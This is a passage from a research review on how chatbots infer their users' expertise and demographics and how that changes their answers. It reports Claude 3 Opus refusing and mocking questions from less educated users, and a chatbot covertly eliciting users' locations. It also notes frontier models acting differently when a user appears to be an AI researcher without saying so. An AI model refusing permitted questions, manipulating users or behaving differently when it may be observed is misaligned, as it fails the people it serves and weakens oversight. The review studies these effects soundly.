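Cao and Huang also tested PASSING with ten graduate students in computer science and artificial intelligence, who played users at each of the five levels. PASSING identified the assigned level 56% to 77% of the time. But the students worked from the same descriptions as the simulated users, and those descriptions use the same five headings as PASSING's form. The system may have identified the levels because the students were following its own definitions. The students also rated the final answers as easy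 to understand, but graduate students pretending to be novices are poor judges of what would confuse a real novice.

### What a wrong estimate costs

PASSING's clearest pattern of error was underrating experts. Across the four tests with simulated users, it recognised 64 of 66 novices but only 35 of 66 experts, and it rated the other 31 too low. ExPerT's instructions also favour low estimates, because they repeatedly warn the model against overestimating the user.

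Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, suggest that underestimating users' expertise hurts their satisfaction more than overestimating it. They had GPT-4 Turbo label about 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, estimating how expert the user was and how expert a reader the chatbot's replies were suited to. By these estimates, the replies were too basic for the user in 4% of conversations and too advanced in 57%. Satisfaction, which a model also estimated from the conversation, was slightly lower when the replies were too basic, but only in complex tasks. Replies that were too advanced did not lower satisfaction, although users wrote more when the replies were close to their own level.

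These are correlations between labels that a model assigned. A bad reply could seem both inexpert and unsatisfying whatever the user's level, which would produce part of the pattern. A novice could also be pleased with an answer they have misunderstood, and a satisfaction score would not show that. Misunderstanding the dose of a medicine could matter more than an expert's irritation at a basic explanation.

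Silent inference takes none of the user's time, but a user who gets an unsuitable reply may never learn that the system misjudged them, and so can't correct it. Typing data make this worse because, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, slow or uneven typing can come from tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment. A person with a tremor could keep getting explanations meant for beginners. Typing patterns can also help identify people.

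Asking users questions takes effort even when a guess would have been right, but it lets them see what the system is trying to find out and object. The phrasing also matters. When Cao and Huang removed the strategies for how to ask, satisfaction as rated by GPT-5 fell in all four simulated tests, by 0.04 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

A simpler option is to let users choose their own level, which worked as well as ExPerT's estimate in Park and colleagues' follow-up. Kostric and colleagues' results suggest caution about self-ratings, but Park and colleagues' students seem to have judged themselves better. On a nine-question quiz after the tasks, self-described novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, depending on the subject, and those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7.

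Whichever method a system uses, a single skill level per person will often be wrong. A doctoral student in computer science can be a novice in physics. The students in Park and colleagues' study also changed their ratings within a session, raising them as a topic became familiar and lowering them when they met a concept they didn't know.

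## A dashboard of what a chatbot assumes about its user

If users could see what a chatbot assumes about them, they could correct its mistakes. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a prototype that displays these assumptions beside the conversation and lets the user change them. It uses linear probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. Chen and colleagues chose probes over asking the chatbot directly because chatbots are unreliable at explaining their own answers. They took the probes' accuracy as evidence that the chatbot has a user model. Later research has weakened that evidence considerably, although part of their argument still holds.

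### Role-played users and two kinds of probe

To train such probes, researchers need many conversations with users whose attributes they know. Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection of real conversations, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate them. For a male user, for example, they requested a conversation between a man and an AI assistant and specified that it should reflect his gender. This produced 13,900 conversations with an average of 7.5 turns.

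As a check, GPT-4 guessed the users' attributes from the conversations, and its guesses matched the assigned labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. GPT-4 couldn't determine a user's education unless it was stated in the conversation. Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary category, partly because gender identity was confused with sexual orientation in the invented conversations.

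The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For a reading probe, they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the activations at its last token. For a control probe, they used the activations at the end of the user's message instead. On conversations held back from training, the reading probes identified the right group 94% to 98% of the time and the control probes 91% to 96%.

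The added sentence prepares the model to name the attribute, so the reading probes' accuracy could reflect an estimate that the model makes only when prompted. The control probes are better evidence about ordinary conversation because they use the model's internal state when it is about to answer the user.

### Changing the assumption and comparing the answers

A probe's weights also define a direction that can be used to steer the model. Chen and colleagues added these directions to the activations at ten layers while the model wrote its answer. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered one answer to each question towards each of two contrasting groups, such as older adults and adolescents. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the groups, which it could do half the time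 by guessing.

With the control probes, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for every question on age and education, 97% of those on socioeconomic status and 93% of those on gender. With the reading probes, it matched 80% to 93% correctly. The control probes were therefore better at changing the answers, although they were slightly worse at detecting an attribute. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the control probes learned from activations the model was using for many different requests, while the reading probes learned from the single task of naming an attribute.

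One change would be hard for a user to notice. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user set to low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available. It could have helped someone with little money by recommending the cheaper option without denying that the other existed.

### Nineteen people and the dashboard

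TalkTuner shows the most likely group for each of four user attributes, with its confidence as a percentage. Every attribute starts as "unknown". Users can fix an attribute at 100% or 0% and have the chatbot answer again. Chen and colleagues had 19 people ask for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, a chatbot with a dashboard they could only view for another, and one with a dashboard they could also change for the third.

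After six turns, the dashboard's guesses about age, gender and education matched what participants reported about themselves 78% of the time on average. (Chen and colleagues didn't ask about socioeconomic status.) Eight participants were surprised that the user model existed or that it was so accurate. But all 19 participants had at least a college degree, and 17 were between 18 and 34. If the other two were under 65, a dashboard that always showed "adult", "college and beyond" and "female" would have been right about age and education every time and about gender for 11 of the 19, an average of 86%. The 78% is therefore not evidence that the probes worked well on real users.

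Averaged over all turns, the dashboard was also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). One woman said she felt a little offended at not being understood. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female, although he had said nothing about his gender. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, where the probe was wrong about the person but consistent with the chatbot's answers. This suggests that the probe was tracking something related to the answers. But the answers may instead have influenced the probe, because it also read the chatbot's earlier replies, and a suggested dress is a cue for "female".

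Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. When one set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three found that it gave more detailed answers when they set the user's gender to male, and one woman asked why it had not recommended hiking after she said she was a girl. The participants compared only a few answers and knew which setting they had chosen, so their findings are weaker evidence than the steering test. But they found changes that Chen and colleagues had not thought to look for, such as the shorter trip.

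Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0). Five said, without being asked, that they preferred the controls to describing themselves in a long prompt. Not everyone wanted bias removed. The man who got the dresses would have been happy with stereotypical advice for men.

The dashboard had mixed effects on trust. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the user model, and being able to correct the model also increased trust. But finding stereotyped answers often reduced it. One woman who got better answers as a "man" said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her profile. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of such inferences for advertising. Most participants were students or researchers,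 many with a technical background, so other users might react differently.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a later interface that uses persona vectors, which are steering directions found by subtracting averages. It uses them instead of probes because they need less data and no classifier training.

### How much the wording predicts

The wording-only classifier that Garg compared with these probes used the frequencies of single words, pairs of words and sequences of two to four characters. Its accuracy is the floor, meaning the score that simple features of the input already make possible. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the distance between them is the headroom. A probe shows that a model adds something only if it scores within the headroom, and the share it covers is

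$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The truth probes that carried over to Spanish–English translations scored 0.97, which covers 94% of the gap between the baseline of 0.49 and a ceiling set at 1. TalkTuner's probes had very different results.

| Attribute | Always naming the largest group | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
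| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the wording-only classifier, and every control probe scores below that classifier. $U$ isn't very useful here because the headroom is so small. For gender, the reading probe leads by two percentage points, which is about a quarter of the headroom but only about ten of the 480 test conversations. Garg therefore compares the scores directly.

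The classifier did about as well with only the user's messages (0.91 to 0.98), so the cues are in what the role-played users wrote. This is unsurprising, since the prompts asked for conversations that reflected the attribute. GPT-4 could not reliably tell the users' education from these conversations, yet a classifier that counts words and letters was right 97% of the time. GPT-4 confused two of the education categories, which may explain part of the difference. A classifier trained on thousands of examples can also learn how GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat tends to portray a user with little schooling, which may differ from how such people write.

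To look for such habits, Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. (The released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.) Garg concludes that the classifier relied partly on the generating model's style. The drop for gender overstates this effect, because even a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reached only 0.77. Measured against the same kind of baseline, accuracy fell by five points for age and seven for socioeconomic status, which fits Garg's conclusion better. If the activation probes kept their accuracy across the two generators, they would be supported by some of the evidence that supports the truth probes.

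Chen and colleagues noted that their probes were generally more accurate in deeper layers, and took this as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. However, each probe uses the activations at only one token, and the model needs several layers to move information to that token from the rest of the conversation. Accuracy could therefore rise with depth even if that information were only a summary of the wording.

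Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model, since probes would also score high on these conversations if it did estimate its user's age. Garg points out that finding out whether it does would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

### What the steering result still supports

Garg's analysis covers only the probes' accuracy. In the steering test, both answers in a pair followed the same question, so the user's words could not have caused the difference between them. As in Andreas's toy experiment, researchers changed an internal state and the text changed as expected. The result is still good evidence that Llama-2-Chat has directions in its activations that can make its answers fit a particular kind of person.

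The success rates are a poor measure of the effect's size, though. GPT-4 only had to match two answers to two opposite groups, so a small but consistent difference would be enough for a perfect score. It is also unclear what the directions represent, because they capture whatever separated the groups in the invented conversations. If the invented men talked more about cars, the "male" direction would partly represent talking about cars. Steering along it could then change the advice even if the model represented nothing about the user.

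In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models multiple-choice questions about the users in a large set of conversations, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and emotional state. They treated each model's own answers as the correct labels because they wanted to know what the model assumed, whether or not it was true. They then compressed each model's activations into 128 numbers, chosen so that a second copy of the model could use them to give the same answers without seeing the conversation.

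Steering with this compressed version changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about its user to the target. Steering with a direction averaged from the ordinary activations changed 21%, and a random direction of the same size changed 13%. On Qwen3-8B, a random direction changed 27%. Steering results therefore need to be compared with those from a random direction, since some answers will change whichever direction a researcher adds.

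Steering also affected attributes it did not target. Even with the compressed version, an average of 37% of Llama's answers about the other 12 attributes changed. This matters for the dashboard because Chen and colleagues assumed, as they acknowledge, that the model represents the four attributes independently. If setting the gender to female also lowers the assumed income, a user could attribute a change in the answer to the wrong assumption.

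Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on artificial cues work on conversations without them. Probes trained on prompts that opened with a planted cue about the user scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, using a measure that weights all groups equally, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on conversations without planted cues. Probes trained on such conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. Part of the drop may come from the labels, which were the planted attributes for the prompts with cues and the model's own guesses for the conversations without them. TalkTuner's probes may have the same weakness, because its conversations were also written to display an attribute, though they are richer than a single planted sentence.

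These results support a narrower claim than the one Chen and colleagues made. Shifting a model's activations along certain directions makes it answer as if for a different person, but the TalkTuner experiments don't establish that the activations shift that way without intervention when a user asks an ordinary question.

### Real conversations and the effect of topic

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used real conversations whose users had reported their own demographics. One collection, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations with participants from 75 countries. The other, the Community Alignment Dataset, provided 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States.

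They asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to identify the PRISM users' demographics from a conversation. The table compares its score, which is similar to accuracy, with the score for always naming the largest group.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
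| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |

Kimi did better than always giving the same answer only for gender and English proficiency. It ran without extended reasoning, which may have hurt its performance, but it is much newer and more capable than Llama-2-Chat.

Probes on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, also did poorly. Neplenbroek and colleagues never tested a probe on someone whose conversations it had been trained on. The probes usually beat simple baselines in some of the later layers. But with only two equally large groups to distinguish, the best scores were around 70, where guessing would give 50. With all groups included, the best were around 40. These are far below the scores on invented conversations.

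The models' advice depended very little on the user's group. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each conversation and recorded three models' answers. Where groups differed significantly, the gap in average recommended salary between the two furthest apart was typically about $360 and at most $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was about 2.5 answers out of 50. However, individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

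The topic of the conversation best predicted these differences. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for a job. Some links are hard to explain. For example, people who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

In the Community Alignment Dataset, a statistical model using topic, wording and demographics explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. A topic in this dataset was usually one of 560 prepared opening messages, so it also determined much of the wording. Topic mattered less in PRISM, where the topics are 22 broad clusters. The next table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to two PRISM users.

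| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discussed the same topic differed by nearly $1,500. Belonging to different groups added at most $14 to that difference, and discussing different topics added more than $170, so most of the variation came from something more specific than these broad topics.

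Topic can still produce differences between groups, because people choose what to talk about. Younger users talked more about looking for work, which may be why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. This is what Neplenbroek and colleagues mean by calling topics proxies for demographics. The proxy seems weak, however, since adding topic to their statistical models typically reduced the influence of the demographic features by only about 14%.

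The effect of topic fits both explanations of how models respond to a speaker. When a user asks about budget travel, the model may assume a low income, or the mention of small sums may simply make smaller numbers more likely later. Neither dataset recorded income, so the study can't test whether the model was making assumptions about it. In most of the Community Alignment conversations, though, the researchers who collected them had given participants an opening message, so if the model was estimating wealth, it was often doing so from a message the user hadn't chosen. Someone given a message about luxury travel would tend to get a higher salary recommendation whatever their own finances.

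### Asking a model to guess

An earlier study seems to contradict these weak results. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to guess eight attributes of each author, including location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%).

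In one example, a commenter described being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 named Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. The comment doesn't mention Australia, so the model needed knowledge from its training to connect the phrase to a city. When a commercial anonymisation tool removed explicit details from the profiles, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text without place names.

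But the researchers produced the correct answers by reading the profiles and recording the attributes they could work out. They kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible (520 profiles with eight attributes each). The 85.5% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers when the text contained enough evidence. The researchers had also picked forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. Neplenbroek and colleagues, by contrast, tested Kimi on everyone who had reported an attribute, whether or not the conversation contained any sign of it. A model that uses clues well can still do badly on such a test if most conversations contain few of them.

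A chatbot could also try to get users to reveal these clues. Staab and colleagues simulated this using GPT-4 for both roles. It played a friendly chatbot that was secretly trying to learn a user's location, age and sex, and it played the users, who were told not to reveal them. The chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time.

Some models guess a user's identity even when the question contains no clues to it. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions, such as how to improve a credit score, which they had screened to exclude signs of the writer's identity. They asked the models to infer the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education, with two options for each, and counted how often a model answered instead of declining. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 answered almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger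 models were not consistently more cautious. Qwen2.5-72B seldom guessed race or gender but guessed education for more than 95% of the questions.

The guesses were heavily one-sided. Most models that guessed a gender chose male more often, and the models overwhelmingly described the writer as white, urban, well educated and well off. For the question "What should I know before going on a cruise?", a model did answer female, on the grounds that women plan leisure travel in advance. It also inferred an urban home from the supposed distance to cruise terminals. (Holmov and colleagues found a similar default when they applied their probes to the average of all users: male, European and middle-income, though with low confidence.)

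Panda and colleagues treat declining to guess as the only correct response. That is a reasonable standard for a deployed chatbot, but their prompt asked for an inference, so some of the answers may reflect instruction-following more than a tendency to profile people. Adding an instruction to abstain when there was no evidence removed almost all the guesses about race and gender, and most of the remaining guesses were about education.

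They also tested whether the guesses were connected to ordinary answers. Three models answered each question three times: with no information about the user, for a man, and for a woman. The answer given without user information was slightly closer in meaning to the one for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed male, for example, the average distance was 0.93 to the answer for a man and 0.96 to the answer for a woman. Panda and colleagues conclude that the inferred gender shapes the answer. However, the subject of the question could influence both the guess and the answer without the guess affecting the answer.

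A model may recognise a particular person as well as guess their demographic group. Coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address in the model's context, and models can identify some authors by their style alone. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher or to belong to certain AI organisations. The models may report less confidence about their own behaviour and be less suspicious of possibly harmful requests. The effects varied by model and by the person recognised. According to Holmov and colleagues' summary of this work, the models rarely mention recognising anyone, and a dashboard limited to age, gender, education and socioeconomic status would not reveal it either.

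## Answers that change with a user's education or phrasing

Neplenbroek and colleagues studied real conversations and found that a user's demographic group made almost no difference to a model's advice. Experiments have found larger differences when researchers state the user's background outright or reword a request so that it seems to come from someone else. Some of these differences only affect style, but others involve wrong answers, missing medical information or a refusal to answer.

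### Questions with a biography attached

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) attached a short user biography to the 817 multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The biographies varied in education, country of origin and whether the user was a native English speaker. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered every question with and without the biographies.

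On TruthfulQA, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers when the user had little education or was not a native speaker. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy clearly fell for less educated users, while GPT-4's slight drops were not significant. Accuracy fell most for non-native speakers with little education. Among highly educated users, country affected only Claude, which did worse for users from Iran than when it was given no biography.

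Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. The other two models rarely refused anyone. Claude refused some questions about nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks that it answered correctly for other users. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience of life in a small village. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in under 1% of its refusals to highly educated users.

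Some of the mockery suggests that Claude had misunderstood its role. One reply included the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English", as if the model were playing the person in the biography. A model playing that person might also choose the wrong answers it expected the person to choose. Role-playing can't explain the refusals that addressed the user directly, and a real user would be badly served whatever the cause. But people seldom introduce themselves with a biography before a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures.

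### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on the leading models of 2026. The most direct follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), tested two fairly small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B. The models had to complete sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others had no biography but gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) or standard English.

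Qwen never refused. Gemma refused much less often when the prompt used a dialect than when it stated an identity. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but their counts suggest that adding a biography increased refusals, not that African American English reduced them. Only 38 of the 1,743 replies they classed as refusals refused on grounds of policy. The rest failed to complete the sentence in some other way, for example by asking for the full prompt. With about 2,200 replies in each condition, this happened 630 times when a biography said the user was a Black man, 116 times with African American English and 95 times with standard English and no biography.

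Changing only the stated race in the biography from "White" to "Black" still raised the estimated chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested how four models explained problems to Indian and American students described in profiles. All four gave more complex explanations to students from high-income families, with differences of 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. Race, caste and gender mostly had no significant effect.

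The best evidence on recent leading models comes from medicine. For *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote many versions of 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. Some versions used medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked for the same information in less technical, less organised language. They put all 4,320 prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

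All five models gave less complete answers to less technical questions, though they almost never refused, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies. GPT-5.4-mini scored the replies for missing substance on a five-point scale, and the average difference was 0.117, equivalent to about one reply in nine being a point worse. The choice of model mattered much more, since the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly seven times as large.

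Using colloquial instead of formal language made no difference to how complete the answers were, so informal wording does not explain the differences in completeness. However, the more technical versions also contained clearer details, and a precise question can call for a fuller answer whoever asks it. Xu and colleagues also collected 300 real posts from people seeking medical help, which they used to check whether the models ranked in the same order as in the main experiment. The posts therefore do not show whether real people with low health literacy get worse answers.

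In this newer test, Xu and colleagues saw no refusals or mockery like Claude 3 Opus's. This is encouraging, but they deliberately chose harmless subjects and never stated the user's education. A smaller loss of information remains, which a user would find much harder to notice.

### Less fluent English

Poole-Dayan and colleagues told models that a user was not a native speaker, but a model can usually infer this from the writing. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of proficiency. They varied content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), each on a four-point scale, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models.

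The models largely did not reproduce spelling mistakes, but requests with weaker organisation and vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while a tenfold increase in model size raised it by about 0.21 points. If the relationship is linear, moving from the lowest to the highest level on the most important aspect would raise quality about as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

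Part of this loss could occur even if the model assumed nothing about the user. A translation with poor "content" has vague ideas and few details, so it gives the model less information. People who compared 100 translations with the originals rated how well they preserved meaning at 4.13 out of 5, so some information may have been lost. The judge, another model, saw a good translation of each request and could mark a reply down for missing something the poor translation had obscured.

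### Phrasing more common among women or men

Two equally fluent people can phrase the same request differently. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests from WildChat: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. They used GPT-4 to rewrite each one in two styles. One had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we"), which earlier research had found to be more common among women. The other was more direct, a style more common among men.

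Replies to the women-associated phrasing tended to use shorter words, easier sentences and a less formal style. The table gives GPT-4's averages. The formality score is higher when a text uses more nouns relative to verbs. The school grades come from a follow-up that also varied the name at the end of the document.

| GPT-4's replies | Emails | Job applications | Resignation letters |
|---|---|---|---|
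| Formality, women-associated phrasing | 60.2 | 66.0 | 59.7 |
| Formality, men-associated phrasing | 63.1 | 67.7 | 61.0 |
| School grade, women-associated phrasing | 9.6 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| School grade, men-associated phrasing | 9.9 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Politeness markers, women-associated phrasing | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Politeness markers, men-associated phrasing | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The women-associated requests were 7 to 60 times as polite, but the replies did not differ significantly in politeness for any type of document. Van Koevering and Field suggest that the models match politeness to the type of document rather than the wording of the request. The replies also did not differ significantly in how confident they sounded.

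The other effects varied by model and type of document. GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama all wrote simpler emails when the request used phrasing associated with women, but Mistral's job applications hardly differed. Gemma's and Mistral's resignation letters showed no significant difference in complexity, though 27 requests are too few to detect a small one. Van Koevering and Field also describe the replies as shorter, but this difference was significant only for GPT-4's emails.

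Most of the differences are small, less than half a school grade. When GPT-4 compared 103 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters, it judged the writers equally competent in 67 pairs and preferred the writer of the men-associated version in 25 of the other 36. This was a partial test with only one model as judge, but it suggests many readers would not notice a difference.

The rewritten requests were also rather artificial. In one, the user asks the model to "sort of polish up" a cover letter and adds "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?" Human raters gave the women-associated versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism, against 4.33 for the men-associated versions and 4.37 for real requests. Fewer than 1% of real WildChat requests contain a tag question, whereas the women-associated email requests averaged nearly one tag question for every two requests. The difference between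 real women and men is therefore probably much smaller than the difference between the two sets of rewrites.

### Whether copying explains the simpler replies

ChatGPT converges on its users' wording, so an informal request might get an informal reply for that reason alone. Van Koevering and Field tested this in GPT-4 by using a property of the request, such as its readability, to predict the same property of the reply. The number of different words in job applications showed the strongest relationship, explaining 34% of the variance. Formality never explained more than about 8%. They conclude that copying can't account for the results.

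But these percentages don't rule it out, because the choice of phrasing explains only a small share of the variance too. If two equally large groups of replies differ by $d$ standard deviations, the share explained by group is

$$R^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4}$$

A difference of 0.4 standard deviations accounts for about 4% of the variance (0.16/4.16). A tendency to copy formality that explains 8% of the variance could produce a difference of that size. Comparing the two phrasings among equally formal requests would be more informative, because it would show whether any difference remains.

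Length is an exception to the copying. GPT-4 gave shorter replies to longer requests for all three types of document.

Van Koevering and Field also tested whether GPT-4's emails were easier to read because they repeated features of the request, such as hedges ("maybe") and the word "we". Some features did carry over, and emails written in response to women-associated phrasing contained 1.5 hedges on average, compared with 1.0 for the other version. But this repetition was not the main reason the emails were easier to read. The four features together explained less than 1% of the variance in readability, and they accounted for only part of the effect on a few measures.

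The model could still be copying in a more general way, such as by answering a chatty request in a chatty tone. In one published example, a user writes "Let's compose an email together", and the model first says it would be happy to help and suggests starting with a basic structure. When the request is direct, the model writes the email straight away. If the measures covered the whole reply, as they seem to, a friendly introduction would make the reply look simpler and less formal even if the email were identical.

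### Names made no difference

In the follow-up, Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. The name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity in GPT-4's replies, but the phrasing still had one.

They also trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B, and the probes identified the phrasing with 99% accuracy and the gender of the name with 72%. They conclude that the network represents the gender of the name but doesn't use it when writing. However, the replies came from GPT-4 and the activations from Llama, so the results don't show that a single model represents the gender without using it. The high accuracy for phrasing is unsurprising, because a program that only counted hedges and tag questions would probably do well.

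Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender and then write stereotyped replies. The result for names is evidence against this, because a model that wrote more simply for women should also have done so in response to a female name, which is a clearer sign of gender than "maybe". GPT-4 more likely responded to the tone itself, and would do the same for a man who wrote that way. Women would still be affected more often if they use such phrasing more.

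### Judgements about speakers of a dialect

Research on dialect gives stronger evidence of stereotypes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They inserted 2,019 tweets in African American English, and translations of them into standard American English, into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that language models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" after each version. No prompt mentioned race. Comparisons of unpaired tweets in the two dialects gave broadly the same results.

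The models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) associated African American English with adjectives that were more negative than those Americans had chosen for African Americans in any study since 1933. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% when the defendant used standard English. For defendants already convicted of murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

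The models can't have produced these results by copying, because words like "lazy" were not in the tweets. A general bias against non-standard writing doesn't explain the results well either, since Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors. But the models were judging a third person from one tweet, so the experiment doesn't show that they give worse answers to users who write in African American English.

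Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same tweets on twelve traits from 1 to 5. The models still gave African American English worse ratings for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap grew when they were shown both versions of a tweet together, although not consistently across versions of Llama. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants. Some of the traits, such as sophistication, may partly measure how standard the writing is, but nonstandard writing is a poor reason to rate a tweet as less intelligent.

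Kondapally and colleagues also trained a model to give both versions the same score. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated the tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them directly.

### Typos and tone in messages from patients

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a patient's message changes the medical advice that language models give. They took cancer patients' questions and health questions from Reddit, and altered them in nine ways without changing the medical facts. GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model then answered. Another model recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

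Models can give different answers to the same message, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the changes they saw when they sent the same message again. The table shows the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Any change in advice | Less care | Less care when the patient needed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
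| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Dramatic language had the largest effect, which could mean that the models gave less weight to such patients' complaints. But extra spaces and lower-case letters also led the models to recommend less care, even though they reveal little about a patient, so much of the effect looks like general instability. Gourabathina and colleagues also describe their results as evidence of brittleness, and do not claim that a given change will reliably push advice in one direction. Overall accuracy did not change, which implies that the models made fewer errors of other kinds as they wrongly recommended less care more often.

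After most alterations, the models wrongly advised against visiting a clinician more often for women than for men, although the researchers had excluded conditions specific to one sex. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test these models on medical exam questions, but answering those is very different from judging how serious a case is. Exam questions rarely contain typos or the exaggerations of a frightened patient.

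These models are several generations old. The 2026 models in Xu and colleagues' study gave equally complete answers to formal and colloquial questions, but the study did not cover typos, stray spaces or dramatic language.

### Why the answers change

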